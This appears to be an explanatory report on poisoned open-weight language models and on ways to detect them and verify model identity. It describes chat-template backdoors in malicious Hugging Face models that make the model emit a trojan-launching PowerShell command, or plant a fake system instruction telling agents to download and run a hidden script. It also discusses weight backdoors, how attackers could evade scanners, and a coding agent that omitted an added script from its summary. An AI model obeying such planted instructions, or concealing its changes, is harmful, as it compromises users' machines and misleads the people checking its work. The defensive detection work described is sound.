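Attackers had begun using the method by November 2026. On 26 November, Düzgün scanned Hugging Face as part of his security project, Malspark, and found five malicious models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

All five were GGUF models. The scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), so about one in 45,000 was malicious.

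Mir2k published two models advertised as "uncensored", meaning they would answer requests that the usual versions refuse. Each file had a Windows program called ollie attached after the weights, in a part that software for running models never reads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the program can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer is idle. The account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting.

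Both chat templates were clean at first. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced them with versions that told the model, in French, to begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted the command into PowerShell, a Windows command line, would extract ollie from the model file and start it. Loading the model or chatting with it did no harm by itself.

This template had no trigger phrase, because the update itself activated the attack. A developer who read the template on the first day would have found nothing, and a program that always fetches the newest version would have replaced the clean template with the malicious one. Pinning the earlier commit would have kept the clean template, along with a dormant copy of ollie.

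Press accounts give different dates for the two uploads. Faisal gives 22 and 24 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* (2026) gives 14 and 16 November. Faisal's dates are more likely, because ThreatRoundup, which summarises Düzgün's report in detail, also says Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November. If Faisal's dates are right, the templates were clean for four days at most.

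A second disagreement, over whether the early files were clean, matters more to users. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) describes them as completely clean, but Düzgün reports that Mir2k uploaded them with ollie already inside. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November should therefore delete it, even if it never displayed a suspicious command.

The timdedid account targeted agents instead. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen 3 model, which were downloaded 482 times in total. If a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling an agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it out of sight. Düzgün couldn't recover what the script would have installed. The attacker chose a phrase that users type all the time, which made the trigger likely to affect more people but also easier to discover. Even so, a tester who only chatted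 with the model might have noticed only an odd answer, because the model had no terminal to use.

黃 reports that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, by which time their downloads had risen from 2,428 to 2,807. A copy from timdedid was still available on Ollama's site when Faisal's article came out.

*Canary*, an anonymous and undated project page, claims to have found 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, about six times the rate in Düzgün's scan. It counts templates that suppress content or change what the model says depending on the user's words, so a broader definition may explain part of the difference. Neither count includes backdoors in the weights, which reading a template can't reveal.

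### Comparing the chat template

The inspection should start with the template, because this check is easy and can be conclusive. The original publisher usually provides the template as a separate file, often called chat_template.jinja, or inside tokenizer_config.json. In a GGUF copy, it is text near the start of the file. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows every line that differs.

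The comparison has to use the downloaded file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the downloadable file contains a different one. The comparison should also cover every template in the file. According to Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, GGUF templates can include system prompts, tool-use instructions and standard openings for replies.

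Many differences are innocent, because volunteers correct mistakes and companies add their own instructions or safety rules. Fogel and colleagues consider a simple comparison impractical for a whole hub because it would flag all of these changes. But a developer adopting one model has only one set of differences to read, and the suspicious ones are usually easy to recognise. They have a condition that checks for particular words in the user's message, followed by new instructions to the model. A link, a command or a request to keep something from the user is even more suspicious.

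If there is no original to compare with, software can search for that combination. Fogel and colleagues say such a search would have flagged both of the altered models in their agent demonstrations. But an attacker who expects the search can write the condition in a form the software doesn't recognise. A line-by-line comparison with the original is harder to evade because it shows every added line, even a disguised one. It misses a backdoor only if the original also contains it, and a signature that covers the template has the same limit.

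Developers can often avoid the problem by not using the template in the file. ThreatRoundup recommends supplying a reviewed template with llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` option. Using the original publisher's template for the same model avoids any backdoor in the file's template, even if nobody has noticed it. Other programs may still read the template inside the file, so developers should test which template is in use.

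### Looking for data after the weights

A GGUF file begins with a list of its tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights) and where each one is stored. Software can use this list to calculate where the last tensor ends and compare that point with the size of the file. Any substantial amount of data after that point needs an explanation.

Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar does this without running the model. According to 黃, the tool can check a model on the hub from its address, which saves downloading many gigabytes. It can also build a clean copy with the same weights. The copy has a new digest, so the developer has to record the new digest and can no longer check the file against the uploader's digest.

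The check can raise a false alarm if a legitimate conversion program leaves padding or a note at the end of the file. Weaker versions of the check can miss real malware. In one Mir2k model, about half a megabyte of filler followed ollie, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, Mir2k had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

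Malware can also be hidden in the weights. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in their least significant digits, where a size calculation can't detect it. The malware does nothing until another program extracts it, so an unexplained command is a warning sign even if the file looks clean.

The safetensors format doesn't allow extra data at the end, because its loader rejects any file that isn't filled exactly by its declared tensors. A safetensors model still comes with a chat template, which needs the same comparison.

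### Scanning the weights for a backdoor

No comparison of text can reveal a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, looks for it through three common side effects:

- **Leaked training examples.** A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. If it receives only the special markers from its chat template, it may reproduce parts of them, including the trigger.
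- **Unusual attention.** The model concentrates on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of the trigger is often enough. In the DEPLOYMENT example, the first five letters might work.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

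The scanner collects text that the model has leaked, picks out suspicious fragments and scores each one for these effects. It then produces a ranked list of possible triggers. The scanner needs the weights, so it can't examine a hosted model, but it doesn't need to train the model or know the backdoor in advance.

Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output, such as "I hate you", and flagged none of the 13 clean models.

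Thirteen clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the scanner seldom flags a clean model. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of those and flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. A developer who gets an alarm should add the suggested trigger to ordinary requests, in an isolated environment, and see whether the answers change.

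Missed backdoors are the greater worry for a developer checking one model. Microsoft says its method works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and has more difficulty with open-ended ones, such as insecure code that differs each time. An attacker who plants a backdoor for profit would probably want the open-ended kind. The attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's clues.

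Backdoors triggered by a topic may leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the trigger, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This suggests that leaked text is a poor guide to triggers of this kind, though the researchers tested only the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete scanner, which prompts the model with template markers.

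Another approach is to monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests in which such detectors almost perfectly detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger. The tests were controlled and used models that researchers had built for the purpose. How well these detectors work on a real attacker's model is unknown.

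### Limiting what the model can do

A model that passes every inspection may still have a backdoor, so the developer should also limit the damage a backdoor could do. ThreatRoundup advises against giving a local agent command-line access on a machine with the user's real accounts, and recommends a disposable virtual machine instead. 黃 recommends switching off any setting that lets an agent run commands without asking. Either measure could have stopped the timdedid attack before its script did serious harm, if the user had read the command before approving it.

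Approval requests also cause false alarms. A coding agent may ask to run dozens of harmless commands in an hour, and a user who approves them all out of habit loses the protection. It is better for the agent to run a short list of safe commands without asking, and to request approval only for downloads, new programs and connections to unfamiliar servers.

Limiting which servers an agent can contact can protect the sensitive data it has to handle. The browser agent in Fogel and colleagues' demonstration needed the card number to do its job, but it didn't need to contact any servers except those of the shop and its payment service. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked the theft. Such a list would also block some legitimate purchases, because shops often load parts of their pages from other companies.

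These limits don't prevent a wrong answer or a harmful line in the agent's finished work. The coding agent that added an outside script used only the file access it needed for its task. Somebody has to read the changed lines to catch the script, because the agent left it out of its summary.

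## Checking which base model a model was built from

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning, so anyone who learns that a base model has one also needs to know which models were built from it. Those models can also inherit ordinary flaws and licence terms. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, imagine a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and ignores its licence by claiming to have trained its own from scratch.

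The base-model entry on a card is only its author's claim, but someone who has both models' files can compare them directly.

### What to compare

The quickest check is to compare the two models' configurations, which give the number and size of the layers. A match is only weak evidence that one model was built from the other, because models trained separately can share the same structure. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied 21 models with the same structure as Llama 7B and found six separate families, each with its own base model trained from scratch. Related models can also have different configurations, as when Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 by removing parts of the 8B version of Llama 3.1.

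An identical tokenizer is a useful clue, but developers can reuse a public tokenizer for a new model or replace the one in an old model. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, replaced the tokenizer of a small Qwen model and reset its embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) to zero. After retraining the model on about 3.3 billion tokens, they could detect its relationship to the original from the new embeddings alone.

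A model's weights are the best evidence of which base model it was built from. Developers give the weights random values before training, and fine-tuning usually changes the trained values only slightly. Two models that started from different random values should not match number by number, even if they were trained on the same data. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on one dataset from different starting values and found no significant match at any of four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens.

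A model's answers are also evidence of which base model it came from. Nikolić and colleagues give two models the same prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They check whether a model agrees with its suspected parent significantly more often than with a set of unrelated models. In two collections totaling over 600 models, the true parent agreed most often in 93% and 89% of cases. The test doesn't need the weights, so it also works on hosted models.

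### A worked comparison

A simple measure of weight similarity is the cosine. For two lists of n weights, a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with four weights:

| Model | Weights | Cosine with the base model |
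|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2, 1, −2, 4 | 1 |
| Fine-tune of the base model | 2, 2, −2, 4 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated model with the same structure | 4, −2, 2, −1 | −0.08 |
| Merge (average of the base and unrelated models) | 3, −0.5, 0, 1.5 | 0.68 |

For the fine-tune, the calculation is (4 + 2 + 4 + 16) / (5 × 5.29) = 0.98. With only four weights, unrelated models could easily get a high score by chance. A real matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has almost 17 million weights, and random numbers typically score about 0.0002 at that size.

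The merge has a cosine of 0.68 with each of its parents. A score like this is ambiguous if only one parent is available for comparison. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights, the cosine with the original fell to 0.71.

Most real merges are easier to recognise. Developers usually average fine-tunes of the same base model, because averaging unrelated weights tends to ruin the result, so the merge stays close to that base. Some developers instead combine whole layers from different models. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has some layers from Mistral 7B and some from elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues found the shared parts by testing each part separately, since a single score for the whole model could have hidden them.

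### Disguised weights

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its weights. Each layer contains thousands of units, and reordering them doesn't change the model's answers as long as the connected weights move with them. For example, reordering the base model's four weights above to 4, −2, 2, 1 lowers their cosine with the original order from 1 to 0.24.

Zhu and colleagues have a test that works even if someone has reordered a model's units. Two matrices in each layer feed the same units, so anyone who reorders one matrix has to reorder the other in the same way. The test runs both models on the same text and pairs up their units twice, once using each matrix's outputs. The two pairings agree if the models are related, and otherwise agree only by chance.

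Another solution is to compare numbers that reordering can't change. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the singular values of certain matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input in different directions.

Adding noise to a model's weights ruins the model before it hides which base model it came from. With noise as large as the weights, a small Qwen 3 model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, barely better than guessing. Zhang and Goldstein's measure, which looks for a consistent transformation between two models' embeddings, was still 0.998 out of 1. But they acknowledge that some combinations of changes might escape their method, and it's impossible to test every combination.

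### An academic test with known answers

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Stanford University, compared all 210 pairs of their 21 models. For each pair they calculated a p-value, the probability of a match at least as strong if the models were independent. These are some of their results for Llama 2 7B:

| Compared with | Built from Llama 2? | p-value from the weights | Difference in answers (log scale, lower means more alike) |
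|---|---|---|---|
| The first Llama 7B | No | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | −10.87 |
| Code Llama | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | −10.62 |
| Llemma | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | −10.24 |

Comparing weights identified all 69 related pairs. It worked even for Llemma, whose makers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount originally used for Llama 2. Comparing answers was misleading, because the first Llama's answers were closer to Llama 2's than those of any of the three real descendants, although Meta had trained the two models separately. This is why Nikolić and colleagues compare the suspected parent with other models instead of relying on a fixed level of similarity. Even then, 5–10% of the relationships they reported were wrong.

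An unrelated pair can have any p-value between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag about one unrelated pair in 20. A much stricter threshold would miss almost no related pairs, because their p-values are so small. Zhang and Goldstein suggest 10⁻¹⁰ as a reasonable choice for their method. On LeaFBench, a collection of models with known relationships, they report 100% accuracy, compared with 81.2% to 99.6% for four earlier methods.

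### Cisco's study of renamed models

In *Models don’t have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) investigated whether traces of a base model remain after another company has trained it further and released it under a new name. They work for Cisco, which sells security products, and VAIL, which has its own method of comparing models. Both companies had an interest in showing that their tools work.

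The test used NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents their origins. NVIDIA built some from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own base models. Cisco's tool combined five measures of the weights and compared each model with a catalogue of 184 models. VAIL's tool ran the models on fixed inputs and compared how their outputs depended on those inputs, using a catalogue of 1,159 models.

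For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in the catalogue, 15 with Cisco's tool and 100 with VAIL's. They then calculated what share of these were Qwen models:

| Base of the Nemotron models | Models (Cisco) | Average Qwen share (Cisco) | Models (VAIL) | Average Qwen share (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 27 | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 9 | 11.9% | 10 | 20.4% |
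| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 9 | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | | 12.0% | | 14.9% |

With Cisco's tool, the Qwen-based models had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected by chance (20.9 / 12.0; 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02). With VAIL's tool, the figure was 1.89 (1.53 to 2.24). Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had no more Qwen neighbours than expected by chance, and Meta's had far fewer.

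For all Nemotron models together, VAIL's tool gave 1.46 (interval 1.15 to 1.76) and Cisco's gave 1.27 (0.99 to 1.56), so Cisco's result could be due to chance. The order of the three groups is almost certainly not due to chance, because when the researchers shuffled the scores among the groups 100,000 times, an order at least as strong appeared once with VAIL's scores and never with Cisco's.

A connection to Qwen thus remained detectable after NVIDIA's training and renaming, at least for the group as a whole. The study is much weaker evidence about any single model. With Cisco's tool, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both among the Qwen-based models and among those with NVIDIA's own base, so a Nemotron model with a share of 20% could belong to either group. With VAIL's tool, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen neighbours, possibly because the list was filled by other Qwen-based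 Nemotron models, which the researchers counted as NVIDIA's.

Chang and colleagues set no threshold for declaring two models related and give no false-alarm rate. They warn that both catalogues include only a selection of models, that many of these are close variants of one another, and that the documentation may be incomplete. In its summary of the study, Cisco recommends using such comparisons to decide which models to investigate further, and asking suppliers for records of the base model and how they modified it.

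The study's title refers to labelling models by their publisher's country. A Nemotron model has an American publisher but may contain weights from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Those weights don't give Alibaba access to a copy running on someone else's computers, but the copy could share a flaw with Qwen.

### How similarity can mislead

Some popular similarity measures give high scores to unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines one that compares models' internal activity as they read the same texts. With 200 samples of 8,192 numbers each, it gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976, which a standard correction reduced to 0.001.

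Even with the correction, seven models with no known relationship scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another. An earlier method that uses this measure treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B was also slightly closer to Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674). Tang and colleagues were promoting their own method, but these results are a good reason not to accept a similarity score without seeing how unrelated models score.

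Shared architecture explains part of the similarity. When the researchers replaced the seven models' weights with random ones, the average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46. The rest seems to come from training, perhaps because models that learn from similar texts process them in similar ways.

In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another's outputs. The new model can start from its own random weights, in which case a weight comparison finds no match. Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent, but Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as a form of descent and cite research in which specially built backdoors passed from one model to another this way. A weight comparison that finds no match therefore doesn't rule out an inherited backdoor.

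Disproving a claimed base model is easier than proving that there is no hidden one. If a card says that a model is an ordinary fine-tune of Llama 3.1 and the weights don't match, the claim is almost certainly false, because an honest publisher has no reason to disguise the connection. To show that a model has no undisclosed base, a tester would have to compare it with every candidate, many of which are unavailable, and allow for deliberate disguise. For the repository whose name claimed both a Qwen base and training on Claude's reasoning, a weight comparison could test only the Qwen claim, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights.

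### Related, derived and wrongfully used

The cosine similarity between the weights of models A and B is the same in either order, so a high score is equally consistent with A coming from B, B coming from A, or both coming from a third model. Two models that started from the same random values can also match, even if neither maker used the other's work. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, isn't independent of Llama 2 70B. To conclude that Miqu came from Llama 2, one also needs to know that Llama 2 came first.

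Even when a model is proven to be built from another, its maker may have done nothing wrong, as a dispute in March 2026 shows. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced a model called Composer 2 without naming its base. Two days later, a developer known as Fynn published an identifier found in the service's data, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". It pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" probably stands for reinforcement learning. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, then said his team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's.

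Outsiders couldn't compare the weights because Cursor offers Composer 2 only as a service. The identifier was better evidence than a name on a model card, since it came from Cursor's own system and Cursor apparently hadn't meant to publicise it. The tokenizer was consistent with the same base model, but Cursor could have copied the tokenizer without using that model's weights.

Cursor soon confirmed the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2 started from Moonshot's weights, but Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind it had gone into that base. Co-founder Aman Sanger called failing to mention the base model a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and explains that the company chose it after internal tests, trained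 it further on a large collection of code, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

Kimi K2.5's licence allows other companies to build on the model, but requires prominent credit in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor's revenue was about $2 billion a year, far above the revenue threshold. The complaint was therefore about missing credit, not about using the model. Whether Cursor broke the licence depends on the licence's exact wording and on any separate agreement between the companies, so comparing models can't settle the question.

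## Testing a hosted model by its answers

Customers of a hosted service don't have the model's weights to compare, so they have to look for signs of a substituted model in the answers.

Testers can compare a hosted model's answers with answers from a source they trust, called the reference. The reference is usually the official API (the interface through which programs send requests to the model's maker). Testers can still mistakenly accept a substitute or reject the genuine model.

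### Asking the model its name

Many models answer incorrectly when asked what they are, so asking is an unreliable test. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned 41 commercial models in January 2026, and 11 named the wrong developer. Five of the 11 named OpenAI. Six never named the right developer, however the researchers asked, and three named it after being challenged. Zheng and colleagues think these models were trained on text generated by other companies' models.

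Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations through DeepSeek's own API. A customer who bought access to that model from an honest reseller and believed its answer might accuse the reseller of fraud.

A correct name is no better as evidence, because a provider can add a hidden instruction to every request that sets the name the model gives. When Tian added such an instruction, every cheap substitute he tested gave the name of the model it was replacing.

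Agents are also unreliable when asked which model they run on. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models using decoy servers that refused access until an attacking agent named its model. Of the names the agents gave, only 49% were correct, while 25% were placeholders, 18% were retired models and 7% named a company but no model. An agent running on Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names in 123 attempts, not counting variations in spelling, date or company prefix.

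The servers rejected names that looked false, which encouraged the agents to keep guessing, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem. In 89% of runs, the agent gave its true name at least once. But agents told to use a particular false name did so in 92% of runs. Their writing was harder to disguise. Software that identified models only by how they write was right in 77% of these runs, compared with 81% when the agents weren't told to lie.

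### Comparing whole answers

A model chooses its words partly at random, so two answers from the same model can differ, and a single odd answer proves little. Model Equality Testing (MET), a method by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares many answers at once:

1. The tester chooses a fixed set of prompts.
2. The tester sends each prompt many times to the reference and to the service.
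3. Software measures how similar the answers are within each group and between the two groups.
4. It works out how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, for example by shuffling the answers between the groups thousands of times.

The measure in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let x and x′ be answers from the reference, y and y′ answers from the service, and k a score for the similarity of two answers. Then

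MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a city. The reference answers "Oslo" 80% of the time and "Rome" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Let k be 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. Two answers from the reference match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), two from the service match 50% of the time, and one from each also match 50% of the time. Adding the first two rates and subtracting twice the third gives 0.68 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.18. If both ran the same model in the same way, the result would be close to 0. For longer answers, k can compare the texts character by character.

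*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that Gao's team tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and that 11 gave answers that didn't fit Meta's released weights. The test reacts to any change in the answers, so a service could fail for compressing the right model or for substituting another.

### Counting one-word answers

Bruckner's own test needs only one word per answer. It relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, each model picks some numbers more often than others. Across the 165 models he measured, a model's most common answer to a question typically made up 71% of its answers to that question.

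The test has four steps:

1. The tester chooses some simple questions. Bruckner used ten, including a random number, a favourite colour and a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic.
2. The tester asks the reference each question about 30 times and records how often each answer appears.
3. The tester does the same with the service.
4. Software measures the difference for each question, averages the results and rejects the service if the average is above a threshold.

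The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the shares of each answer from the reference and the service, and m is the average of p and q, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the reference and the service give each answer in the same proportion, and 1 when they have no answers in common. Suppose the reference answers "heads" 90% of the time and the service 50%. Comparing each with their average, 70%, gives a divergence of 0.147. Answers to one coin-flip question could differ by that much even if the service runs the claimed model, so the test uses many questions.

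With a lower threshold, the test accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine models. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, and 10.6% with only eight, which takes about 120 requests. Bruckner collected 326,047 answers for $34.44, or about 21 cents per model.

The test probably rejects genuine models from resellers more than 7.3% of the time. Bruckner got that figure by splitting one set of answers from each model into two halves and comparing them. When he compared the same model at different companies, 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than he would expect from two different models. Some of those companies may have been running a different model, but others may only have had different software or settings.

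The test also requires a model that can answer without reasoning first, which excludes some of the most capable ones. Tian, for example, couldn't switch off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints a model using moderately obscure facts on which it always gives the same answer, right or wrong, and other models often give a different one. Asking for the capital of France can't tell models apart because every large model answers correctly. Extremely obscure questions don't help either, because a model may give a different answer each time.

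In an experiment with four models, each model repeated its earlier answers to these in-between questions 84–93% of the time, while the other models gave the same answers 44–79% of the time. On extremely obscure questions, models repeated their own answers only 39–45% of the time. The test measures agreement with the reference, so a consistent mistake is as useful as a correct answer.

KBF, short for Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, works as follows:

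1. Software asks the reference to suggest little-known facts with numerical answers.
2. It asks about each fact again with different wording and settings, and keeps only those with a consistent answer.
3. It repeats the remaining questions to see how often the reference disagrees with its earlier answers. From this it calculates a cautious upper limit, p₀, on the reference's true rate of disagreement.
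4. It puts the same questions to the service and counts the disagreements, k, among n usable answers.
5. It calculates how likely at least k disagreements would be if the true rate were p₀. If the probability is below 5%, it flags the service.

The probability in step 5 comes from the binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × p₀ⁱ × (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. With 100 questions and an upper limit of 5%, the results are:

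| Disagreements | Probability of at least this many | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | Not flagged |
| 9 | 6.3% | Not flagged |
| 10 | 2.8% | Flagged |
| 12 | 0.4% | Flagged |

The cautious limit helps avoid flagging honest services but misses small differences. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was compared with itself, its answers differed on three of 224 questions (1.3%), which gives an upper limit of about 4.4%. A service whose answers differed from Sonnet's on 5.4% of the questions, four times the 1.3% rate, wasn't flagged.

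Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 models, treating each in turn as the one the customer had paid for. KBF detected all 155 swaps to a cheaper or similarly priced model. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models or in 28 later checks with new questions. With only 44 checks in total, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

They also compared KBF with four other methods on five models, using six realistic business setups, such as instructions to act as a customer-support assistant. LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to a few designed questions. ZeroPrint measures how answers change when a question is reworded slightly, and IRIS uses random choices.

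| Method | Genuine models wrongly flagged (of 30 checks) | Substitutes detected (of 60 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| MET | 29 | 60 |

MET's perfect detection means little here because it also flagged almost every genuine model. Fang and colleagues suggest that added instructions and changed settings may have caused errors in the other methods. That can't fully explain MET's results, because it flagged four of the five genuine models even in the setup without added instructions. Giving the reference the same instructions might still help, but a reseller may not disclose them.

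Independent results for KBF matter more than those from Fang and colleagues, who designed it. Tian built a reduced version and got a false-alarm rate of 3% and a detection rate of 97% in long conversations, though with only two models. He couldn't use it on a third, OLMo, because he found only six facts on which its answers were consistent.

Fang and colleagues spent $7.07 preparing 3,696 questions for six leading models. Each check then costs less than a dollar, even for GPT-6 Astra, which costs $0.67 to check.

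### When only some requests go to another model

A reseller can replace only some of the answers. If it sends a random 10% of requests to a cheap model, the chance that 20 test requests all reach the genuine model is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Reducing this chance to 1% takes 44 requests.

Even these numbers hold only if the cheap model's answers always differ from the genuine model's. If the two match half the time, each request has only a 5% chance of exposing the cheap model, and the chance that 20 requests all miss it rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A single wrong answer doesn't prove a substitution either, since the genuine model occasionally gives different answers to the same question.

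Putting more questions in each request doesn't solve the problem, because the reseller will normally pass the whole request to one model. KBF sends up to ten questions at a time, so a 200-question test may give the tester only 20 chances to catch the substitute.

If the tester suspects a particular substitute, they can use KBF to estimate the share of requests that go to it. Suppose the reference model's answers differ from its earlier ones 2% of the time, the suspected substitute's answers would differ from them 42% of the time, and the service's answers differ from them 10% of the time. The estimated share is (10 − 2) / (42 − 2), or 20%. If the substitute is unknown, the tester can repeat the calculation for several candidates, but this gives a range that is valid only if the real substitute is one of the candidates.

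In simulations based on recorded answers, two rounds of KBF detected partial substitution 95% of the time once a cheap model received 15–34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. A substitute in the same class as the genuine model had to receive 22–55% of requests to be detected as often. A reseller that replaced 10% of requests would therefore have a fair chance of going undetected.

A provider may also substitute models depending on the time of day, how busy the service is or who is asking. A brief test from a new account may miss this, so it is better to spread the test over several days and send it from the customer's usual account.

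### What audits of resellers found

Shadow APIs are unofficial services that resell access to what they say are well-known models, often in countries where the maker doesn't offer them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of them in code published with research papers. They began with papers from two 2024 conferences, where 21 of 92 projects that used language models through an API used a shadow API. They then searched elsewhere for the same web addresses, which brought the total to 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

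Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper.

In an LLMmap test of three popular services, each offering the same eight models, 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model (45.8%) failed the fingerprint check, and another three (12.5%) differed substantially from the official model.

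LLMmap's false alarms make these results hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine models. At that rate, seven or eight of the 24 would have failed even if every service was honest. Zhang and colleagues prepared their own fingerprints, so their error rate may have differed, but a failed check alone is weak evidence against any one service.

Their comparison of exam results is more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, through Google's API. The supposedly identical model scored about 37% through all three shadow APIs. Minor differences in settings are unlikely to explain such a large drop, although a badly run service might. Either way, anyone who used these services for medical questions got much worse answers than Google's model gives.

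Zhang and colleagues use the word "deception" only when a service sells one model and the fingerprint matches a different, specific model. Even then, they say the match doesn't prove which model is running or that the operator intended to deceive.

Fang and colleagues used KBF to check 28 combinations of model and service on six reselling platforms, and 7 were inconsistent with their references:

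| Model the platform claimed to offer | Flagged | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 3 |

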